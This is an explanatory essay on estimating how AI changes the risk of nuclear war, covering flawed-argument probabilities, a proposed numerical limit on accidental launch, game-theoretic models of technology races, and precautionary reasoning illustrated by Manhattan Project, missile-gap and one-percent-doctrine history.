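The last two rows spread each forecast evenly over 21 years. Their ranges cover the middle half of the answers, while the fault tree's ranges cover 90 percent of the results. The estimates describe different events, so they don't all contradict each other. For example, a terrorist bomb that killed 50,000 people would count in the Lugar survey but not in the 2024 one. Most of the central figures lie between 0.05 and 1 percent, which is a reasonable working range but not a measurement.

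### What AI adds

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much AI adds to the probability of nuclear war. The closest thing is another question in the survey by Williams and colleagues, about a policy in which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would develop a joint method for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command and stop using high-risk AI models there. The median specialist thought this would lower the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 percent.

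These figures do not show what share of the risk comes from AI. The policy would not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, or AI in any country's conventional forces. It could also reduce dangers that have little to do with AI, if officials comparing safety methods found other faults in their command systems. The median participant in the same survey did not change their forecast when asked what would happen if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is one of the main ways AI might threaten nuclear stability.

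It is not even clear whether AI raises or lowers the risk, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains for early warning. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes several ways existing AI could make other dangers worse, but does not try to determine the net effect.

Researchers who use numbers tend to use them for narrower questions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how AI might help states to hide or detect a secret bomb program. It assumes one attempt every 20 years and does not estimate how likely a war would be afterwards. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) multiplies rough probabilities to study how smaller wars could lead to a great-power war or catastrophic terrorism. It gives no figures for loss of control over AI, on the grounds that the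 possible mechanisms are too speculative for even rough estimates.

More data would not make the probability easy to estimate soon. Suppose AI raised the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. If such a war would kill 100 million people, that is an extra 100,000 expected deaths a year, but detecting the change would take tens of thousands of years of records. Governments have to decide about AI long before then, and waiting for better estimates is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, points out that disputed and imprecise probabilities are normal in risk management.

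### When the calculation itself is wrong

An engineer might still calculate that a particular system is extremely safe. Ord and colleagues explain why such a calculation deserves less trust than its result suggests. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and a sound argument A. The full probability is

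P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of a catastrophe that the flawed argument failed to predict. This makes up almost all of the total probability, which is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

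According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. Even if the report had given a probability that low, the answer would still be about one in a million, as long as the chance of a flaw stayed the same.

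A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

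Physicists on the American bomb project considered a catastrophe of this kind in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. A later report from the Los Alamos laboratory found that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it, but the report gave no probability of disaster.

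The famous estimate of the chance that an atomic explosion would destroy the Earth comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. The physicist Hans Bethe denied that there had ever been such a chance. The number may have been Compton's limit, which a later retelling presented as a calculated result.

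Even a genuine calculation of three in a million would not have shown that the risk was that low, because the calculation could have been wrong. If it had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw would have added another ten in a million. Excellent physicists at Los Alamos made a serious error in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of four to eight megatons of TNT. It released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients.

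For most estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Ord and colleagues accept that more work can help. If a second team reaches the same result by an independent method, the estimate is wrong only if both arguments fail.

The argument makes little difference to the yearly estimates in the table, most of which are far above one in a million. But it is a serious problem for any claim that an AI system would cause a nuclear launch less than once in ten million years.

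### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Some analysts want governments to meet that standard. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a War on the Rocks article, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that the United States and China agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, and suggest 1 in 10 million per year. They think a promise to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because people can approve a bad recommendation. Under a numerical limit, each state could use AI wherever it liked, provided the probability for its whole command system stayed below the limit.

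The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to specify which safety features a reactor must have, without considering how likely particular accidents were. A major study in 1975 showed how to estimate accident probabilities, and regulators relied on such estimates more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. This gave designers more freedom. The commission illustrated the approach with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

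Engineers would check a command system against the limit by drawing an event tree, which starts with a single fault and follows what could happen next. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system reports a threat that does not exist. A backup system may correct the report, or an officer may check the original sensor data. If neither catches the error, the false report moves up the chain of command and becomes the basis for advice about a strike.

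Suppose the AI reports a false threat once a year. The backup misses the error 1 time in 1,000, the officers miss it 1 time in 100, and the leaders then launch 1 time in 100. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1 in 10 million chance of a mistaken launch per year, so this one kind of fault would use up the whole limit. If automation bias made the officers miss half of the errors that got past the backup, the probability would be 50 times the limit. Engineers could at least see from the tree how much depends on the officers' checking.

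The proposed limit is very strict. At that probability, a war that killed 100 million people would have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. The limit is also far below most estimates of today's risk. The fault tree's median of 0.9 percent is 90,000 times as high, and even the bottom of its crises-only range is 100 times as high. If those figures are anywhere near right, existing systems would fail the test even without AI. Saltini and Pan would presumably accept this, since they want states to meet the standard whether their systems use floppy disks or advanced AI.

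#### Could anyone show that a system complies?

Operating experience cannot realistically show that the probability of an accidental launch is below one in 10 million per year. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch. Reactor regulators cannot wait three million reactor-years either, so engineers calculate the risk of a large release from the failure rates of the reactor's parts, such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to measure.

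An AI program is harder to divide into parts with known failure rates, but its developers could test it as a whole. If it assesses the sensor data every ten minutes, they would need about 1.6 million simulated assessments without a false warning to show that false warnings would occur less than once in ten years. A computer could run these quickly. But the result would apply only to conditions like those in the simulation, and the developers would have to repeat the tests if they retrained the program.

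The test would still leave a gap between once in ten years and once in ten million years. To close it, the other safeguards would have to reduce the risk a millionfold. Engineers could multiply the safeguards' failure rates together to estimate the combined risk only if the safeguards failed independently, and automation bias and shared training data would undermine that independence. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods are weak at assessing human and organizational failures, which is one reason reactor regulators still require several layers of protection.

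The event tree itself may also be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 percent chance that they have missed an important path to a launch, in which case the real risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is then about 11 in 10 million, 11 times the limit. To bring it close to the limit, they would have to reduce the chance of such an error far below 1 percent, even though they cannot fully inspect the software's reasoning.

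A rival government would have even less reason to accept the number. It would need to know how the warning system is designed, how the software performed in tests and how officers respond to alarms, which are among a nuclear-armed state's most closely guarded secrets. Saltini and Pan say that promises about specific AI features would be very hard to verify. A promise about a probability would be even harder to verify, because two honest teams could examine the same system and reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

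Saltini and Pan concede that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They argue that trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is true, but it is a stronger argument for doing the analysis than for setting the limit. A government that announced that its system had met the numerical limit could create the same false sense of security as one that promised to keep a human in the loop.

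Governments could do much of the useful work without a limit. Williams and colleagues asked about "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear-armed state would search its own systems for ways a false alarm, a technical fault or a human error could lead to a launch, and plan how to prevent it. The median specialist expected such reviews to lower the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 10 percent. An event tree would suit these reviews well. Engineers could draw it with and without a proposed AI system, and reject the system if it gave two safeguards the same weakness, even if they didn't know whether the total risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

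## What do models of arms races say about catastrophic risk?

A government that finds a weakness in its own AI system may field the system anyway if it believes a rival won't wait. Game theorists study such choices with simplified mathematical models, in which each side does what serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. They call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if no side could do better by changing only its own choice. The models cannot give the probability of a catastrophe, because the modelers choose most of the numbers. Such models are more useful for finding out when a side gains by skimping on safety.

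### Safety against speed

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) described the race that most later models start from. Their model is about teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but they expected it to fit other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete to build a technology. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

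For an armed force, capability would include engineers, computer chips and data. Safety would include months of testing before a system is fielded, or a second sensor to catch errors. These precautions take time, so they slow a state down in the race. The smaller the number m, the more a team can gain by cutting safety, relative to differences in capability. If m is 0.1, a team that gives up all its safety gains ten times as much as the largest possible difference in capability. If m is 10, capability usually decides the race.

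Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues first assumed that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

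1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/m.
2. If it wins, its expected payoff is s. If a rival wins, it is s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/m.
3. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/m = 1/n, which gives s = m/(en).

When m is at least en, this formula gives 1 or more, and the teams choose full safety. With two teams, m = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level s of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity raises s to 1 and eliminates the risk. With five teams, m = 1 and full enmity, s is 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent.

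In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses safety s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. Weaker teams therefore take less care. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom bears the consequences of its carelessness, while cutting safety improves its chance of winning. With two teams and full enmity, s is half of c, and the stronger team wins. When m = 1, the winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of catastrophe is 67 percent.

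In the third case, all information is public. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With full enmity (e = 1), the leader accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster if its lead is 0.2, and a 50 percent risk if its lead is 0.5.

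| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| m = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| m = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes beating the rival more valuable. More surprisingly, information can raise it too. Teams that don't know where they stand have little reason to cut safety, since a small cut changes the result only if they are almost level. Once they know they are almost level, they know a small cut would decide the race.

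More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but with private information, e = 0.5 and m = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent for two teams to about 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### When luck also decides the race

In this model, a state with the slightest lead always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed both assumptions for two states that compete for a dangerous military technology. They gave the weaker state some chance of winning. If one state leads by k after both have subtracted their safety from their capability, it wins with probability

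1 / (1 + exp(−dk)),

where d measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins about 60 percent of the time if d is 2, 73 percent if d is 5, and almost always if d is 50. The original model is the extreme case in which d is infinite.

Luck makes the race much safer, because a state has less reason to skip its tests if skipping them barely improves its chances of winning. In the original model, the risk was 50 percent with m = 1, full enmity and no information. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a parameter d, and a lower d means more luck. For the same case, their formula gives a risk of 49 percent when d is 50, 31 percent when d is 5, and zero when d is 2.

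Luck also changes the effect of information. When states learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In other races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The warning about too much information therefore applies best to projects such as improving an existing weapon, where engineers know what to do and the better-funded side will probably finish first. It applies less to a technology that nobody yet knows how to build.

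They also let the losing state affect the danger, and the risk rose as that state's share of the danger grew. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it has less reason to be cautious. This version fits nuclear warning systems better than the original model, because two rivals can both put AI into theirs, and a false alarm in either country could start the war, whichever fielded its system first.

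### The option to wait

Real states can also postpone a decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, field a cautious version, or field a more powerful version that it understands less well. In one of the paper's examples of this trade-off, President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which made a quick response more certain but also made a foolish launch by a subordinate more likely.

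In this model, the risk can be greater when one state is behind than when the two are level. If enmity is high and the trailing state is only somewhat behind, it may see a shortcut as its only way to win, so the risk falls if it catches up. The leader may also rush to get its own system into use before the other side takes the shortcut. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state does not gamble on a shortcut, and the risk rises if it catches up.

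If that is right, a policy that keeps a hostile and capable rival just behind could be more dangerous than one that lets it catch up. The result depends on the winner gaining an advantage large enough to justify the risk. A state that expected to compete again next year would have less reason to take the shortcut.

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster in the model. In a hypothetical example, a state chooses a cautious drone system with a 5 percent risk of disaster over a more aggressive one with a 20 percent risk. Engineers then halve the aggressive system's risk to 10 percent. If the state now thinks that system is worth the danger and switches to it, the risk doubles from 5 to 10 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they would have fielded the aggressive system anyway, so making it safer lowers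 the risk.

### To race or to pause

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the scale limits how much worse a disaster can be than a rival's victory, and at full enmity the two are equally bad. This is a strange assumption when the disaster is human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops it in a game about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant work. Each of two states chooses either to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and put safety first, which carries no such risk.

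A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and −C if there is a catastrophe. If the race is winner-takes-all, it gets 0 when its rival wins safely. In an example with two equally capable states and little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology, each has a 50 percent chance of winning if both pause, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one state races while the other pauses, the paper's formula raises its chance of winning to about 82 percent, but a win then carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If C is above about 1.6, this is less than the 0.5 it would expect from pausing.

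If the gap between a safe defeat and a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times the gap between a safe victory and a safe defeat (C above 1.6), neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. A state whose rival is already racing has less reason to pause, because pausing cuts its chance of winning to 18 percent and the rival may still cause a catastrophe. It should pause alone only if C is above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

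A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If a state that loses safely still gets 0.3, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Uneven capabilities can make restraint harder. With a lead of 0.3 on the paper's scale, the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both states acted alike, so it has little reason to race. The other state can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent by racing against a leader that pauses, and it does so unless C is above about 3.9. The state that is behind also takes the risk in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

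These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. A government that thought the same shortcut carried only a 1 percent risk would break a mutual pause unless C was above about 38, instead of 1.6. Two governments that agree on how terrible a catastrophe would be can therefore still choose differently if they disagree on how likely it is.

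The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, also argues that states are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they used to. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This shows that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be so much worse than defeat that it would stop racing. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their affiliation is a reason to check the paper's assumptions, though not an objection to its algebra.

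### Restraint that depends on watching the rival

In the game of racing or pausing, each side chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing together at speed g.

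A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at the smaller rate β as its rival's capability does. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth than this, (1 − g)α. When the yearly risk is constant above the safety limit, these two amounts are also the thresholds that separate the possible outcomes.

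For example, let α be 20 percent a year, β 10 percent and g one half. The thresholds are then 5 and 10 percent:

- **Below 5 percent a year.** Racing pays even if both firms do it, so they cannot sustain pacing.
- **From 5 to 10 percent.** Both firms would be better off pacing, and they can sustain it. But if each expects the other to race, they race.
- **Above 10 percent.** Racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did.

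High risk can therefore rule out a permanent race, which is the most hopeful result in these papers. But the thresholds in this invented case are far above most estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war. Even a 1 percent yearly risk would not slow these firms at all, partly because they lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to others, as a government presumably would.

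Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm whose progress stays hidden until it deploys a new system can speed up and build a lead before its rival finds out. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year and a disaster risk of 6 percent, pacing can last only if progress stays hidden for no more than about two years. If the growth, the risk and the discount rate were all ten times as high, the limit would shrink to two and a half months, and an armed force can easily hide a software project for that long.

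The hopeful result is also weaker when progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium for that case, which still allows both firms to race however high the risk is. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot make the world safer by stopping alone, because the rival's system poses the danger on its own.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper by the same two economists, reaches a similar result for firms that can't restart once they stop. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

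Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend openness about capabilities, while Armstrong and colleagues warned against it. They differ mainly because the players in their models can use the information in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, players choose their level of safety once, so learning that the race is close only shows them how much they would gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, players can slow down, check that the rival has done the same, and speed up again if it hasn't. Information about a rival is probably most dangerous when a state can respond to it only by speeding up.

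### How much one side's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI laboratories. The race starts with AI that automates the programming of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all three.

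| Case | Duration | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other two rows are results of the model. Under the common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percent. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 8.3 percent to accept the same delay. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from the laboratory counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

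When one laboratory alone slows to the speed the common rule would set, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six technology companies promised safety controls and outside audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent. It would fall further, but the laboratories respond to the added safety by racing faster, which is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues described. If the laboratories also had a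 common limit on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent.

The prize matters so much partly because Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on research, as the scenario assumes. If the race carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, competition for the prize explains, on average, less than half of the difference between racing and the common rule. Below a risk of about 12 percent, no strength of competition makes the laboratories choose the assumed speed. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than the percentages.

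Gan cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding that high risk can rule out a race, yet the laboratories in his own model race at a 75 percent risk. Each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot slow down later in response to a rival. Gan also fits the model to a race, so a race has to occur in it.

If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, Gan's race would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Publishing differs from telling a rival how advanced a secret system is, because the rival also gets the technology. States are unlikely to share weapons technology this freely, but they might share some of what they know. *The IAEA Solution* uses a model in which a leading state shares certain discoveries and the state behind it gives up one kind of technology in return. Under some conditions, both have reason to keep the bargain without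 anyone enforcing it.

### Armed forces are not racing teams

Most of these models assume that the first state to finish the race gains a large and lasting advantage. Some future AI system might provide such an advantage, but today's armed forces buy many systems over decades, and a state that fields a targeting program a year late can still catch up. The calculation with a smaller prize suggests that this should make restraint easier. Leaders may still act as if finishing first were decisive, because a government's choices in these models depend on what it believes it would lose, and it may overestimate that loss.

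The trade-off between safety and speed may also be weaker than the models assume. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, any increase in safety makes a team less likely to win. But an air-defense system that shoots down friendly aircraft is also a bad weapon, so generals have their own reasons to test it, as Horowitz argued. This incentive helps little with a fault that appears only in a nuclear crisis, because generals would see no sign of it during years of good performance.

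All the players in a given model also agree on how dangerous the technology is, while real governments have no reliable estimate. If one government puts the risk at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent, the second will skip more tests and so is more likely to finish first. The winner would then tend to be a state that underestimated the danger, and the real risk would be higher than if both had believed the average of their estimates.

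Finally, a state is not a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders also compete for power at home, on a four-year election cycle, and may make short-term choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

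## Why does fear of the worst case also drive states to race?

A government that rushes to field a risky AI system and one that holds it back can both claim to be preventing a catastrophe. The government that rushes fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage, while the one that holds back fears an accident or a loss of control. A policy that reduces one of these risks may increase the other, so a government has to compare them.

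### Weighing one catastrophe against the other

Suppose that racing lowers the chance of a rival's dominance by b and raises the chance of a disaster by a. Call the loss from dominance R and the loss from disaster D. The expected gain from racing is b × R and the expected cost is a × D, so racing pays only if

b × R > a × D.

For example, racing might lower the chance of a rival's dominance from 30 to 10 percent, a gain of 20 percentage points. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as the rival's dominance, this gain justifies less than 2 points of added disaster risk. The limit depends heavily on how the two losses compare:

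| Disaster compared with a rival's dominance | Added disaster risk that a 20-point gain could justify |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | less than 20 points |
| 10 times worse | less than 2 points |
| 100 times worse | less than 0.2 points |
| 1,000 times worse | less than 0.02 points |

People disagree a lot about which row is right. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which ranked communist rule as worse than nuclear war. They warn that officials who think this way about AI might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of it. They would prefer a limit close to three in a million, a figure they attribute to Arthur Compton.

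The origin of the three-in-a-million figure is doubtful, but Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending humanity. If the bomb project lowered the chance of Nazi domination by 10 percentage points, a limit of three in a million would mean that he considered the end of humanity about 33,000 times worse than Nazi domination. An official who accepts a 10-point risk of losing control of AI to lower the chance of enemy domination by the same amount treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

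Both a and b are changes in probability, so Nordhaus's point about the largest asteroids, that a danger counts only as far as the decision changes it, applies to both sides. Either change could also be in the opposite direction. Racing may raise the chance of the rival's dominance if it provokes a stronger effort from the rival, and it may lower the chance of a disaster if a lead leaves more time for testing.

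### Why "avoid the worst case" gives no answer

Nobody can measure a or b, and the best-known candidate for a rule that doesn't need them is the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under its strong form, governments should restrict an activity that might do serious harm, even without evidence that the harm is likely, and the people who want to go ahead must show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle's strong form "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates some risk, including the choice to do nothing. A defense ministry that followed it could not add an AI program to its early-warning system, because the program might raise a false alarm. It could not keep the old system either, because that might miss an attack the new one would catch.

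Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, or forget that a precaution can have side effects. After years of studying false alarms and surprise attacks respectively, an arms-control expert and an intelligence officer could both apply the principle in good faith and give opposite advice. When a government decides to race, the side effect it is most likely to overlook is its rival's response.

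He still supports some precautions against catastrophe, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two narrower principles for them. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for the second principle. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Third, nobody can assign a probability to some dangers.

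Economists call this last situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. One way to decide under such uncertainty is the maximin rule, which compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers whether regulators should use it for AI. He takes from the philosopher John Rawls three conditions that together make the rule reasonable:

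- the decision-maker cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes;
- the decision-maker cares little about what the risky option could gain;
- the risky option could have an outcome that is almost impossible to accept.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out cases like Pascal's mugger.

A race to build advanced AI arguably meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because a state that holds back may give up protection against a rival, and most governments care about that protection. Maximin also cannot choose between racing and holding back if losing control of an AI could kill everyone, because both options then have the same worst case. A state that races could lose control of its own AI, and if it holds back, a rival could race anyway and lose control of its AI.

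Sunstein is more hopeful when the uncertainty has limits. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. A government could sometimes decide about a race in the same way. Suppose its experts agree only that racing would lower the chance of a rival's dominance by 5 to 20 percentage points and raise the risk of disaster by 3 to 30 points, and that a disaster would be at least ten times as bad as the rival's dominance. Even a 20-point gain would justify at most 2 points of added risk, so the government should not race. If the experts thought the added risk could be as low as 0.1 points, the ranges would no longer settle whether to race.

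The principle about irreversible harm also applies to both fears, since a rival's dominance might be as permanent as a loss of control. A state could follow this principle by keeping enough computer chips and researchers to speed up later, without speeding up now. This would protect the state only if it noticed in time that the rival was pulling ahead.

### Three earlier fears

#### The German atomic bomb

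Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and an early start, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible. Physicists had also come to regard igniting the atmosphere as practically impossible. With a large b and a tiny a, the decision rule supports racing.

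A government that starts a race for a good reason may not stop when the reason goes away. The German project never came close to building a bomb. In 1942, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build one during the war, and in November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the German physicists had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose had disappeared. Almost everyone else carried on, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the US government had other uses for the bomb, above all in the war against Japan.

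#### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States and might destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. In 1960, American intelligence estimates of the Soviet missile force in mid-1961 ranged from about 50 missiles, according to the Army and Navy, to about 200, according to the Air Force. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now usually put the number at about four, fewer than the United States had.

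The precautions created their own dangers. The Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. In January 1961 one of these aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. The United States also put missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. The missiles angered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

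The fear was understandable, because Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles and American analysts could see little of the Soviet Union before they had satellites. Analysts have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have their first one in mid-1953.

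#### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials were worried about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. In his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind attributes a rule for such cases to Vice President Dick Cheney. If there was a 1 percent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind thinks this reasoning shaped much of what followed, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

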